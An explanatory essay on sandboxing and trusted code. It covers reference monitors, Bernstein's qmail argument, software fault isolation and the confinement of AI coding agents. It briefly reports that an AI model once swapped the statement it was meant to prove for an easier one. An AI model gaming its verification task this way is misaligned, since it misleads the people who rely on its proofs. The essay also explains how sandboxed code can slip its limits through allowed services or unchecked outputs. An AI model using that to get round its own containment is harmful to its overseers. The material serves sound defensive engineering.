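# Sandboxing as a security boundary: which code needs strict assurance, and where isolation stops helping

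## What a sandbox is and what it is meant to protect

A sandbox is an environment that restricts what the code running in it can read, change or contact. People use sandboxes to run untrusted software. A browser runs scripts from every page its user opens, a phone runs apps from thousands of developers, and an AI system may run a program that has only just been written. One definition in *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a controlled environment that prevents potentially malicious software from accessing any system resources except those it is authorised to use.

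Much of the practical work of sandboxing goes into that exception, because a program that can reach nothing outside its sandbox can do little for its user. The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes*, an April 2026 explainer on Apple's computers, gives the example of an image editor that could not open a picture in a completely closed sandbox. Its developer therefore adds separate entitlements (permissions fixed in the app's signature) for files that the user picks in a dialog, the Pictures folder, and the camera. Each entitlement makes the app more useful but the sandbox less effective. Some sandboxed apps have so many entitlements that they seem free to do almost anything, so knowing only that an app is sandboxed reveals little about what it can do.

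The main argument for using sandboxes as a security boundary is that they might let developers limit labor-intensive checking, such as audit and mathematical proof, to the smaller body of code outside the sandbox. This depends on four conditions, which are reconstructed from the argument rather than taken from any one author: the isolation holds, the code outside safely handles whatever crosses the boundary, nothing the sandboxed code is allowed to do is itself harmful, and the systems it can reach give it no further power.

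### Two running examples

Someone opens a web page whose author wants to steal the passwords on her computer. The browser's rendering engine has to interpret the page's text, pictures and scripts, all of which come from the attacker. The engine is large and complicated, and if the page triggers an exploitable flaw in it, the attacker's own instructions start running on her computer.

The other example is an AI agent that runs a program it has just written or downloaded. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes a researcher who puts data on wages and employment in a folder, starts a coding agent and states a research question. The agent inspects the data, writes code, runs it, revises it and reports an estimate. Suppose the agent also downloads and runs a statistics package, and nobody involved has read either the package or the agent's code.

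NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent as at least one generative model and the software that equips the model with tools. A tool is an action that the model can request, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, explains that a model can express the intent to call a tool but needs a harness to execute the call. The agent harness is the ordinary software around the model. It passes the model its inputs, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results, repeating this until the task ends.

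Writers still disagree about what counts as a harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven coding agents, counts everything except the model. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires four parts: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of the text the model receives at each step; and at least one control that does not rely on the model following instructions. The last part matters most for security, because engineers can read a harness line by line and a limit in its code applies whatever text the model produces.

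### How a computer keeps programs apart

A running program is called a process. The operating system gives each process its own memory, which other processes cannot ordinarily read. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files, devices and network connections. The processor has at least two states. The kernel runs in a privileged state, with full control of the machine, and ordinary processes run in a restricted one. A process that needs a file or a network connection must therefore make a system call, a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes the general scheme, in which subjects (users, processes) request operations (read, write) on objects (files, network sockets) and an enforcement mechanism authorises the requests.

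A process's privilege is the set of things the kernel will let it do. Erik Poll, in the lecture slides *Application-level sandboxing*, notes that a process usually holds all the permissions of the user who started it. This default causes the trouble in both running examples, because neither a picture decoder nor a statistics package needs the user's tax returns, but each can read them if the user can. The kernel also cannot distinguish one part of a process from another, so it cannot give the picture decoder fewer rights than the rest of the browser. One remedy is to split the program into separate processes. Poll's example is Chrome, where the rendering engines run in separate processes with no access to the local file system or to one another, while a central process keeps the user's full privileges and handles the cookies, passwords and network connections.

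A virtual machine separates programs at a lower level. Software called a hypervisor imitates a complete computer, which runs an operating system with its own kernel. Code inside the virtual machine makes its system calls to that kernel instead of the real machine's kernel.

Attackers often get past sandboxes through errors. A bug is an error that makes code behave differently from what its developers intended. A vulnerability is a weakness in code, design or settings that someone could use to break a security requirement. An exploit is the input or program that uses a vulnerability to do this. For example, a browser routine that miscalculates the size of certain pictures has a bug, which may only crash the browser. If an attacker can construct a picture that makes the routine overwrite memory and run instructions the attacker chose, the bug is also a vulnerability and the picture is an exploit.

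An attacker who writes a hostile page needs an exploit to run arbitrary instructions, because the page's scripts can otherwise do only what the browser offers them. But the package that the agent downloads already consists of arbitrary instructions, so it needs an exploit only to do something its process is not permitted to do.

### Secure against what

A security requirement states what must not happen, or must remain true, whatever a given kind of attacker does. Until someone has written one down, the word "secure" has no definite meaning. A sandbox can work as its designers intended and still meet one requirement while failing another. For example, a sandbox that has no network connection but can read every file on the computer meets the requirement that the agent's program send nothing over the network, but fails the requirement that it not read the user's private keys. If the program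 can instead see only the project folder but has full internet access, the keys are safe, but the program can publish the project's data or attack other people's machines.

Engineers commonly sort security requirements into confidentiality (who can read something), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether it stays usable). A program that fills the disk violates availability even if it never reads or changes a document.

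The requirement should also specify the attacker. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it commissioned a study from a panel of specialists. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the panel's view that the work begins with defining the threats the system must withstand. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), which gives the supporting details, warns that different uses, environments and threats will produce different models of a secure system. The threat that mattered to the Air Force was a malicious user with legitimate access who writes programs to take control of the machine.

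Operating systems of the time already protected users from one another's faulty programs, but Anderson argued that this did not make them secure. Security staff reported informally that accidental disclosures happened less often on shared computers than in the handling of paper documents, and that they did limited damage because the person who came across a secret usually meant no harm. A malicious user looks for cases that the designers overlooked and can use the computer itself to help find them, so software that has run for years without an accident can still be broken by the first person who tries.

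With AI agents it is harder to say who the attacker is. NIST lists hostile data that a model encounters while working, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective. Anderson preferred the phrase "malicious user" partly because it avoided futile arguments about motive. A requirement that holds whatever the sandboxed program does also avoids them, because it holds whichever of these causes is behind the program's behavior.

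### The reference monitor

Anderson's central proposal was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permitted operations in the cells. Anderson used "reference monitor" for the concept and "reference validation mechanism" for the hardware and software that implement it, but later writers often don't distinguish the two.

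The system must always invoke the mechanism, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough that people can be sure their analysis and tests of it are complete. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day that ran on the HIS 635 computer, met none of these three requirements.

That machine did have a monitor of a kind, a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran in a supervisor state in which the hardware suspended the check. The monitor was therefore not always invoked, and code acting on a user's behalf could access any memory. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely. Anderson thought the success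 of several penetration exercises was enough to show that the system could be tampered with. An attacker who reaches supervisor state can add to the operating system or replace parts of it, and so can rewrite the checks.

Smallness is a different kind of requirement from the other two. A very large mechanism might be perfect, though nobody would have good reason to believe it was, whereas a mechanism that programs can bypass or alter is broken.

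The same tests apply to current systems. Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code, defines sandboxing as file-system and network isolation for one tool, the one that runs shell commands. Permission rules, which can allow or deny the use of a tool, are a separate layer. Determining whether a check is always invoked requires looking at both layers, since hiding a file from the shell achieves little if another tool can open it. On size, Poll calls the amount of code behind ordinary operating-system access control "huge" and tells students that the only safe assumption is that a malicious process on a typical system can obtain administrator rights. He offers this as a planning rule rather than a measurement, but it follows from the third demand, because prudent designers assume that a mechanism can be bypassed if nobody can check all of it.

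Anderson's panel saw that a small monitor could form the core of a new operating system shared by all users, or the core of what is now called a hypervisor, running beneath a separate virtual machine for each user. Anderson expected the hypervisor to control programs adequately but worried that it might restrict data sharing too much for some applications, a tradeoff that sandbox designers still face.

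A monitor that meets all three demands still enforces any mistakes in its list of permissions. Poll describes a case from Windows XP in which permission to reconfigure a background service included permission to choose the account it ran under, even the most powerful account on the machine. Many services granted this permission to every authenticated user, so the access check could work as programmed and still let any of those users take over the computer. The monitor concept also depends on conditions such as reliable identification of users, physical protection of the equipment, protected communications and working hardware, which Anderson set aside as separate problems.

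*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports widespread agreement among those who answered NIST's request that fundamental cybersecurity practices remain relevant to AI agents but need adaptation. The analysis reflects the opinions of people who chose to respond, and it leaves open which practices will need the most change.

### Grades of assurance

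Assurance is evidence that code does what it must. Grades of assurance differ in what they can establish and in the resources they require.

| Grade | What it can show | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The code behaves correctly on the inputs that the testers tried | Little per test, since machines can run tests in great numbers |
| Code review | Skilled readers looked for flaws, including design mistakes that tests miss, and found none | Expert time, which grows with the amount of code and recurs with every change |
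| Memory-safe languages | Whole classes of memory error cannot occur, provided that the language's own machinery is sound; errors of logic remain possible | Rewriting existing code, and sometimes slower programs |
| Formal verification | The code meets a written specification on every input, under stated assumptions | Specialist labour that can far exceed the effort of writing the code |

A test that finds no flaws does not show that a system is secure. In Anderson's day, "tiger teams" tested systems by attacking them, and every known attempt had succeeded in breaking in. Anderson argued that if a team had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown, because a team's results depend so heavily on its members' skill and experience. Modern automated testing tries far more inputs than a tiger team could, but it still covers only some of the possible ones.

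A memory-safe language can keep two components apart even when they share a process. Poll points out that without memory safety, any part of a process can reach the memory of every other part, so a boundary inside the process can hold only if hardware or added checks enforce it. But even a flawless program in a memory-safe language may send a password to the wrong recipient if it was written to do so.

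Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, usually with a computer checking the proof. Anderson wanted a proof that the abstract model of the system is secure, and then a demonstration that the working system corresponds to the model. If either step has a gap, they don't establish that the working system is secure. He also wanted assurance about the tools that turn source code into a running program, because a compiler with a hidden trapdoor could make the program insecure even if the proof is correct.

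Review and proof take more work as the amount of code grows. This is a practical reason to keep the monitor small, along with everything else on which a requirement depends (its trusted computing base). One reason Poll gives for sandboxing within an application is that code review can be limited to a small part of the code. An organisation without the resources to verify a browser or a coding agent's downloads might still be able to verify the few thousand lines that confine them.

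## Which code must be trusted, and the case for checking only that code

The US Department of Defense made the trusted computing base (TCB) a standard idea in 1983 with its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, commonly called the Orange Book. The book defined the TCB as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. Evaluators used the book to grade commercial systems. For the two highest grades, the TCB had to meet Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor, and its developers had to exclude any code that was not needed to enforce the policy.

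For judging a sandbox, it is more useful to start with a security requirement and count all the hardware and software it depends on than to start, as that definition does, with the parts built to protect the system. A video player protects nothing, but if it runs with its user's full privileges, a flaw in it can expose every file she has, so it belongs to the TCB for the confidentiality of her files. "Trusted" here means that people rely on the code, whether or not it deserves that.

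A computer has a different TCB for each requirement. In the example of the researcher whose coding agent downloads a statistics package, suppose the package runs in a sandbox that hides her other files and blocks the network:

| Requirement | What it depends on | Is the package in the TCB? |
|---|---|---|
| The package must not read her private keys | The processor, the kernel and the rules that hide her files | No, if these work |
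| The package must not send the wage data to a stranger | All of these, the network controls, and any program outside that acts on the package's output | No, if these work |
| Nobody may tamper with the estimate that she receives | All of these, plus the package itself | Yes |

No sandbox can take the package out of the TCB for the last requirement. The package produces the estimate, so a malicious one can falsify it without opening a forbidden file or contacting anyone. The researcher would have to check either the package or its answer, for example by running the same analysis with unrelated software.

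### Bernstein's test

Daniel J. Bernstein began writing the mail server qmail in 1995 because he was sick of the security holes in Sendmail, then the most popular mail server. In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail, such as a way for one user to take over another's account. The offer excluded attacks that only made the server unavailable and problems outside qmail, such as operating-system bugs. Ten years later nobody had won the money, and in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) asked which of his methods were responsible.

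Bernstein treated every security hole as a bug, which gives developers three ways to improve security: write code with fewer bugs, write less code, or arrange the system so that less of the code is trusted. To reduce the amount of trusted code, he proposed putting most of the code in what he called untrusted prisons, where it cannot violate the user's security requirements no matter what it does or how many bugs it has.

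Bernstein's definition of "untrusted" is stricter than the everyday one, which is roughly "from a stranger". A stranger's package that runs with all the user's privileges is trusted code under his definition, and trusting it is dangerous. His test is to assume that an attacker completely controls the code, work out everything the attacker could then do, and check whether any of it would violate the requirements. The quality of the code doesn't affect the result, so nobody needs to read it.

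Bernstein's main example is the part of Sendmail that extracts an email address from the header of a message. In 2003 the security researcher Mark Dowd found a hole in it that let an attacker take complete control of a server by sending it a message. Bernstein imagined running the same code, with the bug still in it, under an interpreter that enforces two rules:

- The code can learn about the rest of the system only by reading this one message.
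- It can affect the rest of the system only by printing one string, which depends on that message alone.

An attacker who takes over the code can now choose which address it prints. But the attacker wrote the message and could already have put any address in the header, so the bug gives him nothing new. The extractor therefore passes the test. The bug may still produce wrong addresses, but it is no longer a security hole.

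Bernstein pointed out that the result depends on the requirement. He assumed that whoever writes a message may control the address that comes out of it. If a user instead combined attachments from several people and required that no attachment affect the others, the interpreter would have to keep the attachments apart as well.

Bernstein also showed that a developer could build such a prison from ordinary Unix tools. His example was jpegtopnm, which converts a compressed JPEG picture into a plain grid of pixels. Before the program starts, a short setup routine moves it to an empty directory, forbids it to open files or network connections or to start other processes, gives it a user identity that no other process shares, and caps its memory. The program can then do little except read the picture and write out the pixels. Ariel Berkman, one of Bernstein's students, rebuilt almost all of a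 standard Unix picture viewer as a chain of small filters that a developer could easily imprison in this way. Bernstein stated his assumptions that the operating system had no severe bugs and that the processor did not leak secrets from one process to another. He called the second assumption debatable.

### A confined program that fails the test

Netscape, the leading browser of the mid-1990s, used a separate helper program to look up a website's numerical address through the Domain Name System (DNS). In 1996 Ian Goldberg, David Wagner, Randi Thomas and Eric Brewer published a system for confining helper programs. It denied the DNS helper access to the local disk, which looked like a clear improvement because the helper had no legitimate need for the disk.

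In 2002 a security advisory described a flaw in software that performs these lookups. According to Bernstein, an attacker could use it to take control of the helper, falsify every address that Netscape looked up afterwards and steal the user's web connections. The attacker could do this without access to the disk, because the helper's ordinary job was to tell the browser where to connect. Bernstein concluded that confining the helper had made no important difference. With or without confinement, bugs in the helper could violate the user's security requirements, and developers needed to fix them.

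The extractor processes one message and affects one result. The DNS helper handles answers from many sources, and an attacker who uses one answer to take control of it can corrupt the others. Making the helper untrusted would require preventing each source from changing what the others supplied. Bernstein admitted that this is a more invasive change than taking away disk access.

Bernstein made the same complaint about operating systems and virtual machines whose makers say that a small base of trusted code enforces their security. An operating system can keep a mail reader away from other programs, but it doesn't stop one message inside the mail reader from stealing or corrupting another. If the user cares about that, the whole mail reader is trusted code. The same is true of a browser that handles pages from several websites in one process. Most of the 44 security holes that students found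 for a course he taught in 2004 were in programs that people usually, and wrongly, regard as outside the trusted code. One was in a library for playing films, and a user who played an attacker's film could lose control of all her files.

Bernstein proposes combining data from different sources as late as possible. For example, a mail reader that displays a list of subject lines can convert and format each line separately, then merge them at the end. Each step before the merge handles data from a single source and can run in its own prison, so only the merging code must be trusted. If the program merged the lines first, a bug in any later step could let one sender's subject alter another's.

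### The dispute over least privilege

Confining the DNS helper applied the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Security engineers treat it as basic good practice, but Bernstein called it "fundamentally wrong". He argued that taking privileges away may reduce the damage from some holes but almost never fixes them, and that it does not bring anyone closer to a secure system.

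Bernstein included his own early work in this criticism. He had boasted in the qmail documentation that an intruder who took over five of qmail's programs, along with their accounts and the mail queue, still could not take over the system. He later pointed out that an intruder who took over just the program that sends mail to other sites could steal and corrupt all the outgoing mail. He had also emphasised how little of the code could touch files belonging to root, the Unix administrator account, but almost all of qmail could affect users' mail, which belongs to ordinary accounts. He therefore attributed qmail's security record entirely to its low number of bugs, and wrote that minimising privilege had not helped at all.

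Defenders of sandboxing usually reply that limiting the damage is useful even if the vulnerability remains. Bernstein conceded that sandboxing can reduce damage, and this benefit matters more than he allowed, because most developers cannot expect to write code with as few bugs as his. An intruder who can redirect a user's web connections does serious harm, but one who can also read the user's disk does more.

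Confining the DNS helper also reduced the TCB by Bernstein's own standard, but only for some requirements. If the confinement held and Netscape could safely handle any answer the helper gave it, the helper was no longer in the TCB for the requirement that an attacker must not read the user's files. It remained in the TCB for the requirement that nobody hijack the user's connections. Bernstein was counting all of the user's requirements together, so the helper was still trusted because it could violate one of them.

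The two sides are partly answering different questions. Least privilege matters to someone asking how bad the next break-in will be, but deciding which code can go unchecked requires Bernstein's test. A developer who has restricted a program in a dozen ways must keep reviewing it if it can still take one damaging action. In practice the techniques overlap. The prison for the JPEG program uses the same operating-system controls as the confinement of the DNS helper, but applies them strictly enough that the program can do no harm.

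### The flaw in qmail

Bernstein never put any of qmail into a prison, which he called a failure. Qmail's security therefore depended on having no serious bugs anywhere in its code.

In 2005 Georgi Guninski, a security researcher, published three vulnerabilities in qmail, which arose because it assumed that the length of any array it stored would fit comfortably into a 32-bit number. That assumption fails for arrays of several gigabytes. Bernstein rejected the report, arguing that nobody gives gigabytes of memory to qmail-smtpd, the process that receives incoming mail. He was right about that process, because its startup script caps its memory, at roughly 7 megabytes in the version for Debian 10, a Linux operating system. In his 2007 paper he wrote that the closest qmail had come to a security hole was an overflow Guninski had pointed out, and noted that the standard configuration had kept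 it harmless.

*Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020), an advisory from the security company Qualys, showed that this protection had a gap. The same flaws affected qmail-local, a separate process that delivers messages to users on the machine, and a remote attacker could reach it by sending mail. Every qmail package that Qualys looked at limited the memory of qmail-smtpd, but none limited the memory of qmail-local. Qualys built a reliable attack on Debian's package in its default configuration. The attack needed 4 gigabytes of disk space and 8 gigabytes of memory, and it let the attacker run commands as any user except root and a few system accounts.

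The limit Bernstein had relied on was still in place in 2020, but it had never covered the process that the attack used. He replied that his website had long mentioned the assumption about array lengths, and that he ran every qmail service under a memory limit and recommended that others do the same. Qualys reported in a follow-up message, *Re* (2020), that he considered this a vulnerability in the operating system's startup scripts and had not paid the bounty.

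The scripts were in the TCB, whoever deserves the blame. Keeping users from stealing each other's data depended on both qmail's code and a memory limit that the people who packaged qmail for each operating system had to set correctly. A reviewer who read only qmail's code could have found its assumption of a memory limit reasonable, and one who read only the scripts would have had no reason to see a missing limit as a security hole. Qualys's patch puts an upper limit in qmail's own memory-allocation function, where a reviewer of the code can see it.

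Both sides of the least-privilege dispute can cite this case. The attack did not reach root, so qmail's division into separate accounts may have kept an intruder from altering the operating system. But the intruder could act as any ordinary user, which the qmail guarantee had ruled out, and developers still had to fix the bug despite the separate accounts. The flaw also went unfixed for fifteen years in unusually carefully written software. Help Net Security's *Vulnerability in Qmail mail transport agent allows RCE* (2020) noted that qmail was still widely regarded as among the most secure software available.

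### The argument, premise by premise

The case for limiting strict assurance to the code outside the sandbox runs as follows:

1. A large system contains more bugs than its developers can find, and some of them are security holes.
2. Strict assurance costs more as the amount of code grows, so developers can afford it only for a small part of the system.
3. A sandbox can hold most of the code in such a way that this code cannot violate the security requirements, whatever it does.
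4. Bugs in the sandboxed code are then irrelevant to those requirements.
5. Developers can therefore limit strict assurance to the code outside, and if that code has no security holes, the system meets its requirements.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second may weaken as proofs become easier to produce. The argument depends mainly on the third, because the fourth only restates what it means for code to be untrusted, and the conclusion then follows. The four conditions state what must be true for the third premise to hold, and Bernstein's examples illustrate most of them.

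Isolation means that sandboxed code can affect the outside only through the boundary. For the sandboxed JPEG program, the kernel must block it from opening new files and connections, and the processor must not leak other programs' secrets to it. Evidence about isolation consists of recorded sandbox escapes, attempts to rule them out (such as the machine-checked proofs for seL4, a small kernel), and studies of how many known attacks a system with little trusted code would have stopped. Something designed as a sandbox may still fail to isolate. An article from USENIX, a computing research association, discusses WebAssembly, a format for programs meant to run in a sandbox. Bugs in the compilers that translate WebAssembly into machine instructions have broken the sandbox, even where sandboxing was an explicit aim of the code. The article proposes compilers that guarantee the sandbox, either through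 machine-checked proofs or through careful use of the memory-safe language Rust.

The condition on crossing data is that the code outside the sandbox safely handles anything the sandbox passes to it. A working JPEG decoder produces only well-formed bitmaps, but an attacker who controls the decoder can write any bytes at all. Bernstein overlooked this difference when he wrote that an attacker who seizes the JPEG program can produce any bitmap he likes, which the attacker could have done anyway by supplying a suitable picture. The attacker might, for example, announce a picture of ten pixels and send a million. If the viewer outside relies on the announced size, it may overwrite its own memory, and the attacker then escapes the sandbox without breaking the isolation. Most of the evidence on this condition comes from browsers, whose central processes constantly receive messages from sandboxed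 ones. One response is the Rule of 2 from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, under which developers must never combine untrustworthy input, a memory-unsafe language and high privilege in the same piece of code.

The condition on permitted actions fails when sandboxed code can do harm within its rules. The DNS helper failed this condition because its job was to supply addresses, and false addresses were enough to hijack connections. Similarly, a coding agent with permission to change the project folder can delete the project. Neither better isolation nor more careful handling of messages would help in these cases. The evidence on this condition concerns what people allow sandboxed programs to do. For AI agents, that can include changing files, running commands and acting through a user's accounts.

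The remaining condition is that no system the sandboxed code can reach gives it further power. Suppose the researcher's sandbox lets the statistics package connect only to a company server that stores software. If that server will fetch any web address on request, the package can send the wage data to a stranger by having the server fetch an address with the data written into it. The server is then part of the TCB for the confidentiality of the data, although someone who examined only the researcher's computer would not see this. Programs have used allowed services to get beyond their limits in past incidents.

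The conditions do not specify how much code is left outside the sandbox. Bernstein was optimistic that the amount would be small but wrote that he did not know how small.

Bernstein preferred putting code like the JPEG program in a prison to removing all its bugs, because building a prison takes less work and gives more confidence. He still thought it conceivable that all the software on his laptop could be made free of bugs, since he had heard of systems with half a million lines of code that people believed to be bug-free. He expected most programmers to refuse even to try separate processes and interpreters because they would think them too slow, but he argued that people need secure systems even if they run ten times slower than those in use at the time. The USENIX article reports finding no earlier way of running WebAssembly that offered both strong security and high performance, which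 suggests that slowness has been a real obstacle.

### How many bugs would be left

Bernstein illustrated his argument with a computer that has 10,000N words of code and one bug in every N words, or about 10,000 bugs in total. He did not calculate a probability from these figures, and the arithmetic from here on extends his example.

Suppose that isolation works perfectly and leaves 1% of the code trusted. If bugs are spread evenly, about 100 of the 10,000 bugs are in the trusted code. If stricter methods reduce the bug rate in that code by a factor of r, the expected number of trusted bugs is 100/r. If bugs also occur independently, the number remaining follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events. The chance that none remain is then e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number, 100/r.

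| Share of code that is trusted | Bug rate in trusted code | Expected bugs in trusted code | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Unchanged | 10,000 | Practically zero |
| 100% | 1,000 times lower | 10 | About 0.005% |
| 1% | Unchanged | 100 | Practically zero |
| 1% | 50 times lower | 2 | About 14% |
| 1% | 1,000 times lower | 0.1 | About 90% |

Isolating 99% of the code and leaving the rest at its usual quality still leaves about 100 bugs in the trusted code. Making all the code a thousand times less buggy, without isolating any of it, leaves about 10 and would take far more work than improving only 1% of it. Isolating 99% and improving the remaining 1% a thousandfold makes it likely that no bugs remain in the trusted code.

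Bernstein's figures for mail servers show roughly how much careful programming can reduce bugs. He knew of four bugs in the 1.0 releases of qmail, which had about 120,000 words of code. Sendmail's release notes reported hundreds of bugs in releases from the same years, which had about 180,000 to 230,000 words. The bug rates differ by a factor in the tens, although "hundreds" is vague and both counts include only bugs that people had found. A fiftyfold reduction seems possible for an exceptional programmer, but a thousandfold reduction probably needs something closer to formal proof.

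The table overstates the risk by counting every bug as a security hole. If only one in ten bugs in the trusted code were a hole, the fiftyfold improvement would leave an expected 0.2 holes and about an 82% chance of none. The table may also understate the risk by assuming that bugs are spread evenly. The code left outside a sandbox often does the hardest work, such as checking permissions and interpreting messages from an attacker, so it could easily have a higher bug density than average. At five times the average, the thousandfold improvement would leave an expected 0.5 bugs and about a 61% chance of none.

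Independence is also doubtful, because bugs have common causes. A programmer repeats the same misunderstanding in several places, or several programs use the same faulty routine, as qmail's did. If the average number of bugs stays the same, this clustering makes it more likely that there are none. For example, if the average is two bugs and they always come in groups of five, the average number of groups is 0.4, and the chance of no bugs rises from about 14% to about 67%. But when bugs do occur, the attacker has several ways in.

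A shared assumption is a worse problem for the calculation. If the whole trusted part is designed around a memory limit that nobody has set, fixing bugs one at a time will not help, and a low bug rate is a poor guide to the risk. The figures are useful mainly for showing how the amount and quality of trusted code combine, and the actual percentages deserve little weight.

### Buterin's secure core

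In 2007, Bernstein could assume that strict methods were practical only for small amounts of code. AI systems that write proofs may be changing that. Vitalik Buterin (2026) predicts in *Vitalik*, a translation of his essay *A shallow dive into formal verification*, that software will continue to divide into a "secure core" and insecure parts at its edges. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain on which programs hold and transfer money. He is especially concerned about bugs because a thief who finds one in such a program can take all the money it holds, and the owners cannot get it back.

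He envisions edge programs running in sandboxes with only the permissions they need. If one fails, the core can still protect the user, but if the core fails, she may lose her data and money. Developers should therefore keep the core small, shrink it further if they can, and use the added capability from AI to make it more secure. He expects the core to include all or part of the operating system's kernel, Ethereum itself, the hardware for computations that don't need to be fast, and some systems for internet-connected devices.

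Buterin expects AI to produce a lot of hasty code and, by default, more bugs. He accepts this at the edges, where software with minor bugs can be better than no software. For the core, he wants AI to write both the code and a mathematical proof that it behaves as required. Proofs that a computer can check have existed for nearly 60 years but have remained a specialty because they are tedious to write. An AI model can work on one for hours without supervision because the proof checker rejects any mistake in the reasoning. A person then only has to read the statement the model proved. This check matters because a model Buterin was using once replaced the statement it was supposed to prove with an easier one.

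He considers formal verification most useful where the goal is much simpler than the code that achieves it. One of his examples is a STARK, a compact cryptographic proof that a program run on a given input produces a given output. The software is very complex, but its central security property is simply that if the proof checks out, either the program produces that output or someone has broken the underlying cryptography. Isolation can be similar, since "this program cannot write outside its own memory" is much shorter than the compiler or kernel that makes it true. Many edge programs, such as word processors, have goals that nobody can state in a few lines, so sandboxes would still be necessary even if proofs were easy to produce.

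Buterin also described how verified software has failed. In 2011 researchers found that CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, could generate a faulty instruction when a program needed a very large block of memory. The proof's model of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number, on the assumption that a later tool would catch oversized values. In 2025 a programmer found that a verified cryptographic library gave different results on different machines, because its developers had not completed the proofs for the code written for one family of processors. Buterin attributed these failures and two others either to proofs that covered only part of the code or to developers who forgot to specify an important property. He added that a proof can miss attacks outside its model, such as recovering a secret key by measuring a chip's power consumption.

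He concluded that "provable correctness" cannot mean that software does what people want, because nobody can write down human intentions in full. A proof compares one formal description with another. He recommended expressing the same intention in several ways, as a fast program, a slow but readable one, a list of properties and a set of tests, and having a computer check that they agree. This makes mistakes less likely, though he acknowledged that ten versions could be provably equivalent and all contain the same fatal flaw.

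Bernstein's objection to least privilege applies to the edge programs in Buterin's proposal, which get only the minimum permissions for their tasks. Netscape's DNS helper, which neither needed nor had disk access, came close to that standard. But if a task requires a dangerous permission, the minimum includes it. An email assistant has to read and send mail, so an attacker who takes it over can forward the user's correspondence to himself, and even a flawless core would allow it. The assistant is therefore still trusted code with respect to the user's mail, and someone has to check it or divide it into parts that cannot leak the mail.

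## How isolation is enforced, and what each mechanism leaves trusted

Bernstein's prison for the JPEG program relied on the Unix kernel to refuse new files and connections, so the kernel remained part of the trusted code. Developers can also enforce isolation with a compiler, a hypervisor, a second kernel or a checker that inspects machine instructions. The choice determines how much code must be correct for the isolation to hold, how much of that code a hostile program can attack, and how much the isolation slows execution.

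Apart from hardware leaks, a program can affect things outside its sandbox by accessing their memory or by making system calls. Running programs in separate processes protects memory. The kernel keeps a page table for each process, which the processor uses to translate the program's addresses into physical addresses, and the table leaves out memory that belongs to other processes. This adds little overhead while a program is computing, but switching between processes is slow, and two closely linked components may need to switch thousands of times a second.

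### Software fault isolation

Software fault isolation (SFI) separates components within a single process. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) introduced it for programs such as the POSTGRES database, which could load data types that its users wrote in C. A faulty data type could corrupt the database, but moving it to a separate process would have made queries much slower.

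With SFI, a compiler gives the component its own region of memory. It also inserts extra instructions before each write or jump whose target it cannot determine in advance. Suppose the region runs from 0x20000000 to 0x2FFFFFFF on a machine with 32-bit addresses. (The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which each digit stands for four bits.) Every address in the region begins with the digit 2 and no other address does, so the inserted instructions only have to force the first digit to be 2:

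1. The component is about to write to 0x7A001234, which belongs to another part of the program.
2. An AND instruction with 0x0FFFFFFF clears the first digit, giving 0x0A001234.
3. An OR instruction with 0x20000000 sets the first digit to 2, giving 0x2A001234.
4. The write goes to 0x2A001234, inside the component's own region.

A stray write may corrupt the component's own data, but it cannot damage anything else. A correct component works as before, because the mask does not change an address already in the region. The mask hides the error, which makes debugging harder. Wahbe and colleagues described an alternative that stops the program at the faulty instruction, but it takes four extra instructions instead of two.

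*Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Tan, 2017) explains how a later system, PittSFIeld, reduced the mask to one instruction, which in the example would be an AND with 0x2FFFFFFF. This still turns 0x7A001234 into 0x2A001234, but it turns 0x5A001234 into 0x0A001234, which is outside the region. That is still safe if no memory is assigned to addresses beginning with 0, because the processor stops the program when it tries to access one. The technique limits how many sandboxes fit in one process, since the part of the address that identifies each region may contain only one 1 bit.

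### Why jumps need limits too

An attacker who exploits a bug can often choose where the program continues running. If he could make it jump directly to the write instruction, it would skip the mask. He could also make it run code outside the region.

Wahbe and colleagues solved the first problem by reserving a few registers, the small storage slots inside the processor. Every risky write takes its address from a reserved register. Only the inserted instructions can change that register, and they always leave it holding an address in the component's region. A jump that skips the mask may therefore cause a write to the wrong place, but still inside the region. A similar mask keeps jumps within the component's code. The code and data are in separate regions, so the component cannot overwrite its own instructions to remove the masks.

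Instructions on Intel's x86 processors vary in length, so if a program jumps into the middle of one, the processor may read the remaining bytes as a different instruction that no tool has checked. PittSFIeld and Google's Native Client (NaCl), a system for running compiled programs in Chrome, divided code into blocks of 16 or 32 bytes. They kept each mask in the same block as the instruction it protected and allowed computed jumps to land only at the start of a block. With 16-byte blocks, this means setting the last hexadecimal digit of the target to 0. Tan reports that the padding needed to line up the blocks helped make 64-bit NaCl programs about 60% larger.

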